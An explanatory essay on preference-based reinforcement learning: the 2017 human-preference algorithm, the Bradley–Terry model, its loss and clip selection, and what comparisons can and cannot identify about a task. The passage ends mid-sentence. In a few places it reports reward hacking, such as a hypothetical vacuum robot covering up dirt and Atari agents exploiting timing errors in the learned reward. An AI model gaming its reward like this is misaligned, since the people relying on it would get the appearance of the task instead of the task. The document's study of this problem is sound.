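# Learning from human preferences as a way to specify a task

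## Specifying a task by comparisons instead of a reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. Only the reward specifies the task, so somebody has to decide what reward each step of behaviour should get. The rule that assigns these rewards is the reward function.

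People usually define a task by writing a reward function by hand, which is hard for many tasks. Instead, a person can watch two short clips of the agent's behaviour and pick the better one. After several hundred of these comparisons, a program can work out a reward function that agrees with most of them, and the agent then trains on that function. Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied this method to simulated robots and video games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), using clips one to two seconds long.

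One of their robots, the Hopper, exists only in a physics simulator. It has a single leg with three motorised joints, and its standard task is to move forward. The researchers wanted it to do a backflip. Anyone who watches a clip can tell whether the robot flipped. Putting the flip into a formula is harder, because the formula can refer only to what the simulator reports at each step: joint angles, speeds, the height of the body, the commands to the motors. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the company's announcement of the work, the backflip is "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The researchers did write a reward function for it, which took them two hours. In words rather than code, the reward at each step was

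backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor power + 0.05 × backward speed)

where motor power is the sum, over the three joints, of the motor command times the speed of the joint. The formula contains no term for a full turn or for a landing. It pays for spinning backwards and pays more for doing so high up, and the flip has to come out as a by-product. It did come out, but OpenAI judged it "a lot less elegant" than the flip that the robot learned from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. That verdict rests on two animations side by side and not on a measurement, though the difference in working time is plain enough.

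*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) uses the term "reward specification" for providing an agent with a reward function. Roy points out that many researchers never have to do this because they work on established benchmarks that come with one. In a practical application, the choice of reward can decide whether the project succeeds. The other approach can be called "preference specification", because it defines the task through answers to the question "which of these two is better?" The goal still begins as an idea in someone's head, and the person judging the clips has to know it, but it reaches the agent through comparisons instead of a reward function.

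### What each way of conveying a task asks of a person

In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag list three ways a person can convey a task to a learning robot: define a reward function, supply target trajectories for the robot to imitate, or compare two trajectories that the robot proposes. A trajectory is the record of observations and actions over a stretch of behaviour, often a whole attempt at the task.

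The designer of a reward function has to anticipate what could go wrong, and *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) names four common problems. The agent may collect the reward without doing the job. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera sees no dirt may cover the dirt up. The reward often has to guide the agent towards a solution as well as define the goal, and balancing the two is difficult. Some outcomes, such as the death of a patient in a simulated cancer treatment, ought to count as infinitely bad, but an infinite penalty breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite number. And when a task has several aims, the designer must choose how to weight them, often without knowing the right weights. The 0.3 and the 0.05 in the backflip formula are weights of this kind,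 and the idea of a backflip doesn't determine them. Once written, though, a reward function can score every step of every attempt without further human work, however long the training runs.

Demonstration requires a person who can perform the task skillfully. The agent then either copies the person's actions or infers a reward function that would explain them, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. For the backflip, the person would have to steer three joints of a one-legged body in real time. Christiano and colleagues give robots with many joints and a very non-human shape as the typical case in which demonstration fails. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) adds that some tasks are too hard for people to perform well with any body, and that good demonstrations are expensive to collect in the quantity that imitation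 may need. Where a competent demonstrator exists, though, Wirth and colleagues observe that one demonstration can stand for many preferences, since the method may treat the demonstrated trajectory as better than all others.

To compare behaviours, a person only has to recognise the better one when they see it. Akrour and colleagues call this the least demanding of the options, though that is their assessment and not an experimental finding. But the clips come from the agent, so the person has to stay available while it trains and can choose only between things it already does. OpenAI noted that the method is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about which behaviour looks correct, so an evaluator who misreads a scene passes the mistake on to the agent.

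A person could also watch the agent and score each action. Zhang and colleagues treat such scores as a separate kind of guidance, which likewise requires the trainer to judge the task but not perform it. However, the trainer has to use the same scale for every clip, whereas choosing the better of two clips requires no scale.

### From answers to scores

Reinforcement learning requires numbers, and a comparison yields only an order. The Bradley–Terry model is the usual way from one to the other. It gives every item a score and assumes that the log-odds of preferring one item to another equal the difference between their scores. (The odds are the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio.) For two clips A and B with scores *s*(A) and *s*(B), this means

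P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*(A) − *s*(B)))

The judge picks A 50% of the time if the scores are equal, 73% if A's score is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how likely one player is to beat the other. The two scales differ only in their units, and one unit of Bradley–Terry score equals about 174 Elo points.

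One can solve the model for the scores that fit people's answers. Suppose people judge each pair of three Hopper clips 100 times. The Hopper completes a flip in the first clip, turns halfway and lands on its head in the second, and just falls over in the third. People prefer the flip to the half-turn 73 times, and the half-turn to the fall 73 times. The odds in both cases are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. So the flip scores about 1 point more than the half-turn, which scores about 1 point more than the fall. Setting the fall at 0 gives scores of about 2, 1 and 0. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 would fit equally well, because the formula uses only the differences between scores.

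We can also use these scores to predict the remaining comparison. The flip is 2 points above the fall, so people should prefer it about 88 times in 100. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, call this property the transitivity of odds, which means that the odds of the flip against the half-turn, multiplied by the odds of the half-turn against the fall, must equal the odds of the flip against the fall. This requirement and the idea that each item has a single strength are enough to derive the whole model.

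Real judges may not follow the rule. Suppose they preferred the flip to the fall only 60 times, perhaps because some of them disliked how the robot landed. No set of three scores can reproduce all of these answers, and the fitting procedure finds the scores that make the observed answers most probable. When every pair has been judged the same number of times, these scores correctly predict each clip's total number of wins. In this example they are about 0.46, 0 and −0.46.

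| Pair | Consistent answers (of 100) | Model after fitting | Inconsistent answers (of 100) | Model after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip preferred to half-turn | 73 | 73 | 73 | 61 |
| Half-turn preferred to fall | 73 | 73 | 73 | 61 |
| Flip preferred to fall | 88 | 88 | 60 | 72 |

The clips stay in the same order, but the gaps between their scores shrink by more than half, and the model is now wrong about every pair. Scores fitted to comparisons are therefore a compromise whenever the judges' answers do not follow a single scale.

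Perfectly consistent answers cause a different problem. If people preferred the flip to the fall every time, the odds would be infinite, and no finite gap between the scores would fit best. Hamilton and colleagues explain that the fitted scores stay finite only if, however the items are split into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. The size of a gap is estimated from how often judges disagree with each other or with themselves, so answers with no disagreement determine the order of the items but not the distances between their scores.

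Two more steps connect this to reinforcement learning. First, the score of a clip is the sum of the rewards for its steps, so an answer about two clips constrains the rewards for the steps in them. In the robot experiments of 2017, a clip lasted 1.5 seconds and covered between 15 and 60 steps, depending on the task. Second, because the agent keeps producing new behaviour and a judge normally sees a given clip only once, the method fits a function (a neural network in the 2017 algorithm) that assigns similar rewards to similar situations. This function is called the learned reward, reward model or reward predictor, and it applies what is learned from each answer to clips that no one has judged.

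Researchers often count the answers in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. Ten such answers can single out one possibility among 1,024, since each halves the number that remain. When OpenAI writes that the backflip needed 900 bits of feedback, it counts one bit per comparison, which is the most that a choice between two clips can carry. A predictable answer, such as a preference for a clean flip over a motionless robot, carries much less.

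### Comparisons before 2017

The statistics are much older than the machine learning. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone used comparisons between pairs to measure things that have no physical unit, such as how extreme an opinion seems to readers. A year later, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo wrote down the model now known as Bradley–Terry in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model use different curves to turn a score difference into a probability, but according to Hamilton and colleagues, they usually give very similar results in practice.

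Around 2011 several groups began to train agents on preferences. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) was motivated by robot swarms. The designer of a swarm knows what the group should do, but doesn't know what reward each robot should receive and cannot demonstrate the behaviour. In the paper's method, the robot repeatedly shows a candidate policy, an expert ranks it against others, and the robot updates its estimate of what the expert values and uses it to construct the next candidate. The paper tests the method on one robot in a maze and on two interacting robots.

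Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues also combined preference learning with reinforcement learning in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), but they ranked individual actions. Their program tried each available action in a given state, followed the current policy to the end of the attempt, and ranked the actions by their outcomes. The same researchers published a formal framework for the approach in 2012.

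*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) showed how few comparisons could be enough. Its algorithm chooses which trajectory to show the expert next by how useful the expert's answer is likely to be. It was tested on two standard problems. In one, a car, described by its position and speed, has to climb out of a valley. In the other, a program sets the monthly dose of a cancer drug for a simulated patient, described by tumour size and toxicity. The expert was also a program, which for the cancer problem preferred whichever treatment gave the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity after 12 months. After about 15 comparisons, the algorithm performed as well as inverse reinforcement learning, which was given an expert's trajectory at the start and needed 2 rounds on the cancer problem and 7 on the car problem. These results are averages over 101 runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation.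 However, both problems were small, with only two state variables each, and the simulated expert never made a mistake.

Akrour's group worked on both limitations. *Interactive Robot Education*, by Akrour and colleagues, allowed for wrong answers, whether from error or lack of interest. *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, moved from simulation to a physical robot, the e-puck. A further paper from 2014, *Programming by Feedback*, learned a reward function from preferences. According to Christiano and colleagues, the continuous tasks in this line of work had four degrees of freedom (independent ways for the system to move), and the other tasks were small and discrete.

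Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) came closest to the later method of asking questions, because their judge compared trajectories that could be short. They assumed that the experimenter could reset the system to any state, so that both trajectories began from the same point, and that the judge preferred whichever was closer to an unknown target policy. That policy was a simple weighted sum of features that the researchers had chosen beforehand to describe the situation. In the experiments, the answers came from the same statistical model that the algorithm used to interpret them, rather than from people, and Christiano and colleagues considered it unclear whether the method would work with real human feedback.

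Much of this research relied on features. If a reward is a weighted sum of a few well-chosen features, a small number of comparisons can determine the weights, but someone or something has to supply the features. Akrour and colleagues' 2012 system automatically grouped similar sensor and motor readings into clusters and described each trajectory by the share of time it spent in each cluster. Christiano and colleagues describe the features in this system and in Akrour's 2014 system as hand-coded, which is not quite right for the 2012 system. Its utility was still a weighted sum over the clusters, a form too simple to express what matters in, say, the picture on a video game screen.

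The 2017 work removed several of these restrictions. The robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, the video game agents learned from screen images without hand-made features, and for most tasks the judges were contractors who did not know the algorithm. Comparing clips instead of whole trajectories kept the human time manageable. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's experiments had, but estimated that theirs took less than ten times as much human time.

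## How the 2017 algorithm works

Christiano and colleagues trained two neural networks at the same time. The policy receives an observation and returns an action. The learned reward receives an observation and an action and returns a number. In the video games, the learned reward receives the last four screen images instead, because a single image doesn't show which way a ball is moving.

Three processes run at once:

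- The agent acts, the learned reward scores every step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total.
- A program cuts pairs of clips out of the agent's recorded behaviour and shows them to a judge.
- Another program refits the learned reward to the comparisons collected so far.

The agent sends recorded behaviour to the judge, the judge sends comparisons to the fitting program, and the fitting program sends the learned reward's new parameters back to the agent.

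The agent needs far more experience than a person could watch. For the backflip, the simulated robot went through about 70 hours of experience, according to OpenAI, and the learned reward scored all of it. The 900 comparisons contained 1,800 clips of 1.5 seconds each, which add up to 45 minutes, or about 1% of what the robot did.

The processes don't have to run at the same time. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) alternated between them in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers. They froze the learned reward while the agent took 100,000 steps, then refitted it, and repeated this 500 times. When people did the judging, they labelled a batch of clips about every six hours.

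The method also requires little code beyond an existing reinforcement learning system. OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* describes a code release with a part for each process: an example agent, a web page for judges, and a reward predictor that plugs into any agent. Without the agents, the release is less than 1,000 lines of Python.

### From an answer to a loss

The judge sees two clips, A and B, and can choose A, B, "tie" or "can't tell". The program stores the clips with two weights, which are (1, 0) if the judge prefers A, (0, 1) if the judge prefers B, and (½, ½) for a tie. If the judge can't tell, the program discards the pair.

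A tie and "can't tell" need different treatment because a tie is evidence that two clips deserve about the same total reward, while "can't tell" provides no evidence about their rewards. For the task in which the agent has to hold a pendulum upright, the instructions told judges to expect many ties between clips of a fallen pendulum, and many "can't tells" when the pendulum was off the side of the screen.

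The fitting program then applies the Bradley–Terry model, with the summed learned rewards *R*(A) and *R*(B) as the scores of the two clips:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*R*(A) − *R*(B)))

The sum weights every step equally, which assumes that the judge is indifferent to when something happens within a clip. Christiano and colleagues mention giving later steps less weight as an alternative.

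A plain sum of rewards can still express a preference for steady behavior. In the Reacher task, a robot arm has to keep its tip close to a target, and judges were told that being near for a while and far for a while is worse than staying at an intermediate distance. A sum captures this if the penalty grows faster than the distance. For example, if the penalty is the distance squared, an arm that spends half the clip at distance 0 and half at distance 2 gets an average penalty of 2 per step, while an arm that stays at distance 1 gets a penalty of 1 per step.

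The fitting program measures how badly the learned reward predicts the answers with a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For one comparison with weights *w*(A) and *w*(B), it is

loss = −*w*(A) ln P(A preferred to B) − *w*(B) ln P(B preferred to A)

and the program adds this up over the stored comparisons. If the judge picked a clip, one of the weights is 0, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual answer. It is 0 if the model was certain of that answer, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The rewards with the smallest total loss are also the ones that make the judge's answers most probable.

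This is an ordinary classification problem with two classes, "A is better" and "B is better", and that is how imitation's *Preference Comparisons* presents it. (Imitation is an open-source library of reward-learning methods that includes a version of the 2017 algorithm.)

The loss for a tie is smallest when the two sums are equal, but even then it is ln 2, or about 0.69. Ibarz and colleagues point out that the lowest possible average loss therefore depends on the share of ties. Ties are common in games where points are rare, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, because both clips may contain no points. A high loss in such a game doesn't necessarily mean that the learned reward fits badly.

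### One update, worked through

Suppose the learned rewards add up to 1.2 for clip A and 0.4 for clip B, and the judge picks A. The gap is 0.8, so the Bradley–Terry model gives that choice a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or 69%.

The algorithm doesn't use this number directly. It assumes that the judge answers at random 10% of the time, and half of the random answers would pick A. The predicted probability becomes

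0.9 × 0.69 + 0.05 = 0.67

and the loss is −ln 0.67, or 0.40. Without the allowance for random answers, it would have been 0.37, so here the allowance hardly matters. It matters a great deal when a judge presses the wrong key on an easy pair. Suppose the learned rewards favour A by 8 points and the judge picks B. The table shows the loss for both gaps.

| Gap in favour of A | Judge's answer | Loss without the allowance | Loss with the allowance |
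|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | A | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | Tie | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | B | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| 8 | A | 0.0003 | 0.05 |
| 8 | B | 8.0 | 3.0 |

The 2017 algorithm assumes a 10% chance that the person comparing two clips answers at random. The predicted probability of either answer is therefore at least 5%, so the loss from a mistaken label can't exceed −ln 0.05, or about 3. Without this assumption, the loss would be roughly equal to the difference between the clips' predicted total rewards when that difference is large.

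According to Christiano and colleagues, the allowance for error is necessary because people make mistakes at a constant rate, however obvious the right answer is. Without it, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a judge will misjudge a pair with a gap of 8 only about once in 3,000 times. Ibarz and colleagues later found mistakes in 5% to 10% of human labels, so the assumed rate was about right, if slightly low.

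The allowance affects the fitted rewards more than the cap on the loss suggests, because the rewards are adjusted according to the slope of the loss, meaning how much it would fall if the gap changed slightly. For the mistaken label at a gap of 8, the slope is 1.0 without the allowance, the largest any label can have, and 0.006 with it. The algorithm therefore almost ignores an answer that contradicts a very confident prediction. This limits the damage from a judge's slip, but it also means that a single correct answer does almost nothing to fix a learned reward that is confidently wrong.

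### How one label reaches individual steps

Because a clip's score is the sum of its steps' rewards, raising the reward of any step in clip A widens the gap between A's score and B's by the same amount. A label in favour of A therefore pushes the rewards of all steps in A up equally and those of all steps in B down equally.

In the example with sums of 1.2 and 0.4, the slope is 0.29. Suppose each clip has 25 steps, every step's reward can change separately, and the program changes each reward by 0.01 times the slope. Each reward then changes by 0.0029, and each sum changes by 25 times as much, so A's sum rises to 1.27 and B's falls to 0.33. The predicted probability of the judge's answer rises from 67% to 70%, and the loss drops from 0.40 to 0.36.

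This one label doesn't show which of the 25 steps made clip A better. The network learns that from the overlap between clips. If clips were three steps long, and A passed through situations *x*, *y* and *z* while B passed through *x*, *y* and *w*, the label would push the rewards for *x* and *y* up because they are in A and down by the same amount because they are in B. The net effect would be to raise the reward for *z* and lower it for *w*. Real clips seldom share exact situations, but the network tends to give similar situations similar rewards, so the pushes still partly cancel. Over hundreds of comparisons, reward builds up on whatever is common in the preferred clips and rare in the others.

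The learned reward still gives some credit to whatever usually happens just before a good event, because both tend to appear in the same clips. Christiano and colleagues describe it as positive for behaviours that typically come before high reward, and OpenAI showed agents in *Breakout* and *Pong* whose predicted approval rose before they scored. This can help the agent, since it gets some of its reward earlier.

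Ibarz and colleagues compared the learned reward with the true game reward by plotting one against the other over stretches of 25 steps and of 1,000 steps. With simulated judges, the two generally agreed better over the longer stretches, so the learned reward gets the totals roughly right but assigns some of the reward to the wrong moments. In a few games, an agent could exploit these timing errors.

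### Fitting a network to a few hundred labels

The learned reward has many more adjustable numbers than there are labels. For the robots, it is a network with two layers of 64 units, with 4,096 weights between those layers alone, while a typical robot experiment used 700 human comparisons. A network this size could memorise the comparisons and still give useless rewards to new behaviour, which is called overfitting.

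Christiano and colleagues guard against overfitting by holding out 1/e of the comparisons, about 37%, and testing the network on them. They also penalise large weights, which keeps the fitted function simpler, and adjust the strength of the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. If the training loss is 0.40, for example, the held-out loss should be between 0.44 and 0.60. A higher value suggests that the network is memorising the training comparisons, so the program strengthens the penalty. A lower value means that the network could fit the data more closely, so the program relaxes the penalty. In the games, the network also uses dropout, which ignores a random half of its units at each training step.

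The learned reward is the average of three networks, called an ensemble. Each network trains on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appear several times in a sample and others not at all. The networks therefore make somewhat different errors, and averaging cancels some of them out. Disagreement among the networks also gives a rough measure of uncertainty, which the algorithm uses to choose new questions.

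The algorithm rescales each network's output before averaging, because otherwise the network with the largest numbers would dominate. It also normalises the rewards that go to the agent. It sets their mean to 0, because the comparisons don't determine a zero point, and fixes their standard deviation at 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the games. Using 0.05 let the researchers keep the training settings they used with the real game rewards.

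Training can fail if the rewards and screen images are not normalised correctly. Matthew Rahtz rebuilt the algorithm as a side project and wrote about it in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). For a couple of months, no training run succeeded because both were normalised incorrectly. The fault was hard to find because the reward network still predicted the comparisons well. Accuracy on comparisons measures only whether the better clip gets the higher total reward, but the agent trains on the reward at every step, so the size of those rewards also matters.

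### Which clips the judge sees

The agent's recorded behaviour contains far more pairs of clips than a person could judge. The algorithm randomly draws ten times as many pairs as it needs, and each of the three networks predicts the probability that the judge will prefer A. The algorithm then sends the judge the pairs for which these predictions have the highest variance.

Suppose the networks predict 90%, 50% and 10% for one pair of clips and 50%, 50% and 50% for another. Both sets average 50%, but the algorithm picks the first pair. At least two of the networks must be wrong about that pair, and the human's answer will help to correct them. When all three predict 50%, they may agree that the clips are equally good, in which case the answer would improve them little.

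Christiano and colleagues call this rule a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. They write that the algorithm would ideally pick the question whose answer has the highest expected value. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble and chose pairs at random, because the ensemble slowed the fitting without improving the results.

The length of the clips is a compromise between the judge's time and the information in the answer. Christiano and colleagues found that with very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. With longer clips, the time per comparison grew in proportion to the length. The team chose roughly the shortest length at which that was true, 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds, or 25 steps, for the games. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. One likely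 reason is that a longer clip spreads the credit from a single answer over more steps.

Short clips cut from ongoing behaviour usually start in different situations. In a game, one clip may show an agent with three lives left and the other an agent with one. The formula adds up rewards only for the steps inside a clip, so the judge should ignore everything that happened before. The contractors' instructions were to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and not to worry about how the agent got into its situation. They were to treat a clip as average play if the agent was already dead when it started, but as definitely bad if they saw the agent die.

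### When the judge labels them

People start judging the agent's behaviour before it has learned anything. In the robot tasks, the first 25% of the comparisons use a policy with random settings. In the games, the first 500 comparisons do, and the learned reward is trained on them before the agent starts learning. Without this initial training, the agent might learn a bad policy from meaningless rewards and never recover.

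After that, labelling slows down as training goes on. In the games, the rate after *T* steps is roughly proportional to

5,000,000 / (*T* + 5,000,000)

and for the robots the constant is 2 million instead of 5 million. Ibarz and colleagues kept the games schedule for runs of 50 million steps. The table shows what the formula implies for a run of that length, leaving out the 500 comparisons at the start.

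| Steps so far | Labelling rate compared with the start | Share of labels already collected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 million | 50% | 29% |
| 10 million | 33% | 46% |
| 25 million | 17% | 75% |
| 50 million | 9% | 100% |

The schedule has to provide labels both early and late in training. The agent trains on the learned reward from the beginning, so that reward needs to be good early. But as the agent's behaviour changes, it reaches situations that never came up in the first clips, such as those that follow once it has learned to return the ball in *Pong*. The learned reward may be inaccurate in these situations without newer labels, and the researchers found that training on early labels alone could produce bizarre behaviour.

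Old labels can also outweigh new ones as they accumulate. In the games, the algorithm fits the reward model to only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so labels on recent behaviour still affect the fit when the total is large. With human judges, the schedule for collecting labels was only approximate because the contractors worked at uneven rates.

### Training the policy on a changing reward

The agent trains on the learned reward instead of the usual one, and in principle it can use any reinforcement learning algorithm. But the reward for the same behaviour changes whenever the fitting program updates the network. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly towards actions that led to more reward and had worked with changing rewards in earlier research.

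The 2017 algorithm uses advantage actor-critic (A2C) for the Atari games, which runs 16 copies of the game in parallel and makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than a second network had predicted. It uses trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the robots, which limits how much each update can change the policy.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" uses the standard settings except that, for TRPO, it adjusts the small bonus the agent earns for keeping its actions varied. The learned reward changes as more labels arrive, so an agent that settles early on what the reward favours now may fail to discover what it will favour after the next thousand labels.

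The algorithm can also work without policy gradients. Ibarz and colleagues used deep Q-learning, in which the agent stores its past steps and learns from them repeatedly. Stored rewards would go out of date whenever the learned reward changed, so they stored the steps without rewards and computed the rewards each time the agent used them. They judged this approach about as successful as policy gradients, though scores in individual games differed widely.

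### Removing hidden information about the task

An experiment on learning from comparisons is a fair test only if the agent can't learn the task any other way. Standard benchmarks reveal the task in at least two places.

One source of information about the task is the rule for when an attempt ends. In the standard Hopper task, the attempt ends when the robot falls over. Even if the learned reward were just 1 point per step, the agent would learn to stay upright, because it gets no more points after falling. The documentation for the imitation library gives two other examples. In CartPole, an attempt ends when a pole tips over, so any constant positive reward teaches the agent to balance it. In MountainCar, an attempt ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so any constant negative reward teaches the agent to get there quickly. In both tasks, the comparisons would only have to establish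 whether the reward is positive or negative.

Christiano and colleagues therefore removed early endings. A robot that falls stays in the attempt, and the task's true reward includes a penalty for falling, which the agent has to learn about from the comparisons. The games still restart after the last life, but the agent receives no signal that a life or a game has ended, so it experiences one continuous game. Simulated judges counted a penalty at the point where a game ended, except in *Pong*. Making all attempts equally long also means that moving the reward's zero point adds the same total to every attempt, so the arbitrary zero point chosen in normalisation doesn't favour long or short attempts.

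The score displayed in Atari games could also give away the reward, because a network that sees the screen could learn to read the digits. The researchers covered the score with a black rectangle in all seven games, and blanked out the count of enemy ships in *BeamRider* and the speedometer in *Enduro*.

The standard robot tasks penalise large motor forces. The researchers removed this penalty from the true reward because judges can't see these forces in a video clip, and so can't convey a preference about them.

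*imitation* (2022), the paper on the library of the same name, warns that attempts of varying length have confounded earlier evaluations. The library's documentation describes a case where an algorithm meant to learn from expert demonstrations reached a third of the expert's performance without seeing any. By default, the library now stops with an error if it detects attempts of different lengths while learning from comparisons.

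Removing the endings can make a task harder, though. In *Seaquest*, a submarine has to surface regularly for air, or the player loses a life. The agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained never learned to surface. Running out of air led only to a small penalty at the end of the game, and an agent that stayed underwater made up for it by shooting more enemies.

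## Theory: what comparisons determine about a task

More comparisons reduce random error in the learned reward, but even unlimited comparisons would leave some facts about a task undetermined. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. An agent doesn't need the judge's exact reward function, because any function that makes the same policies best is enough.

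Christiano and colleagues say that a reward function *generates* a person's preferences if the person prefers one clip to another whenever the first has the higher total reward. If researchers know such a function, they can grade the agent by the total reward it earns. Otherwise they have to describe the goal in words and let a person judge the resulting behaviour. Some tasks have no reward function that generates the person's preferences, and when one exists, there are always others.

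### Adding a constant to every step

Take two clips of 25 steps and add 1 to the reward of every step. Both totals rise by 25, so the gap between them stays the same. For clips of *k* steps and any constant *c*,

(*R*(A) + *kc*) − (*R*(B) + *kc*) = *R*(A) − *R*(B)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only this gap, so the constant *c* doesn't change which clip the judge prefers or the probability of each answer. No number of comparisons between clips of equal length can determine *c*.

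The constant matters when the agent can influence how long an attempt lasts. Suppose a robot in a maze gets a reward of −1 per step until it finds the exit, which ends the attempt. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes it to +1.

| Behaviour | Steps | Total at −1 per step | Total at +1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route to the exit | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| Long route to the exit | 30 | −30 | 30 |
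| Wandering until a time limit | 1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

The short route is the best behaviour under the first reward function and the worst under the second, but comparisons can't distinguish the two functions. In this maze, comparisons provide no information, because every clip of a given length has the same total reward and a judge who goes by totals would call every pair a tie.

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proved that comparisons based on summed reward may fail to identify a reward function equivalent to the true one when attempts can differ in length. They proposed that people instead judge how far a clip departs from the best possible play, and showed that unlimited comparisons of that kind would identify an equivalent reward function.

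Comparing clips of different lengths would also reveal the constant. If one clip has 10 steps and the other has 20, adding *c* to every step changes the difference between their total rewards by 10*c*. Artificial labels are another option. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) added 50 pairs of clips with computer-generated answers to each set of comparisons, to compensate for what the summed-reward model leaves undetermined. The 2017 experiments avoided the problem by removing early endings.

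The constant is also harmless if attempts never end and the agent discounts future rewards, so that a reward *n* steps ahead counts γ^*n* times as much as one now, where γ is a little below 1. Adding *c* to the reward at every step then adds *c*/(1 − γ) to every policy's expected discounted total, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

But comparisons may not reveal γ either. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that when clips are a single step long, γ has no effect in the summed-reward model, although it often affects which policies are best. Suppose an agent can have 1 point now or 2 points five steps later. If γ is 0.9, the later reward is worth 1.18 now, so the agent should wait. If γ is 0.8, it is worth only 0.66, so the agent should take the 1 point. Comparisons of single steps would show only that 2 points are better than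 1, whichever value γ has.

### Order without distances

Suppose the Hopper can end up in one of three ways: a full flip (A), a half-turn (B) or a fall (C). A judge always prefers A to B, and either one to C. The robot can get B for certain, or try a jump that leads to A half the time and to C the other half. Which should it choose?

The judge's answers don't settle this. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove it with two reward functions that both fit the answers perfectly. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

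| | A | B | C | Average for the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward function | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.25 | B for certain |
| Second reward function | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | The gamble |

The choice depends on whether the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C, but a judge who always answers the same comparison the same way reveals only the order of the three.

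A judge whose answers sometimes vary provides more information. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gaps are ln(70/30), or 0.85, and ln(80/20), or 1.39. The gamble averages 0.27 less than B, so the robot should choose B. If the percentages were swapped, the gamble would average 0.27 more than B. The order of the outcomes is the same in both cases, so the robot needs the percentages to tell which choice is better.

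This inference requires knowing the link, the rule that turns a gap in reward into a probability of choice. Wang and colleagues give an example in which people prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 80% of the time, and A to C 90.3% of the time. The Bradley–Terry curve fits these frequencies with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386 for A, B and C. A curve made of straight lines fits them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

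An even gamble between A and C is worse than B under both curves. People agree more often about B and C than about A and B, so any link that rises with the gap puts B farther from C than from A. An uneven gamble can be better than B under one curve and worse under the other. If the bold jump leads to A 61% of the time and to C 39% of the time, it averages 0.02 less than B under the Bradley–Terry curve and 0.005 more than B under the other. (The proof in the paper swaps the two probabilities, but the reversal needs the larger one on A.) The differences are tiny in this example, which has to satisfy three frequencies at once, but they show that perfect knowledge of the frequencies may not determine the best policy.

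The 2017 algorithm's allowance for random answers is also an assumption about the link. If 90% of answers favour one clip, the implied reward gap is 2.2 without the allowance and 2.8 with it. If 60% do, the gap is 0.41 without it and 0.45 with it. The allowance increases the larger gap by 29% and the smaller one by 11%, so it also changes the odds at which a gamble is worth taking. An error that multiplied every gap by the same positive number would do no harm, because it would leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

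The same problem can arise without any randomness in the environment. Suppose a judge consistently ranks single steps A over B over C, and the agent must choose between doing A then C and doing B twice. The ranking doesn't settle this choice, but a comparison between the two-step clips would, so longer clips can provide some of the missing information about how much better one step is than another.

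### What unlimited comparisons leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which reward functions remain indistinguishable after unlimited comparisons. It assumes a finite number of situations and actions, a known discount factor, and a judge who either never errs or errs exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. With unlimited data, every pair is compared many times, so the frequency of each answer is known exactly.

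Their results involve a change to the rewards called potential shaping. It gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ to

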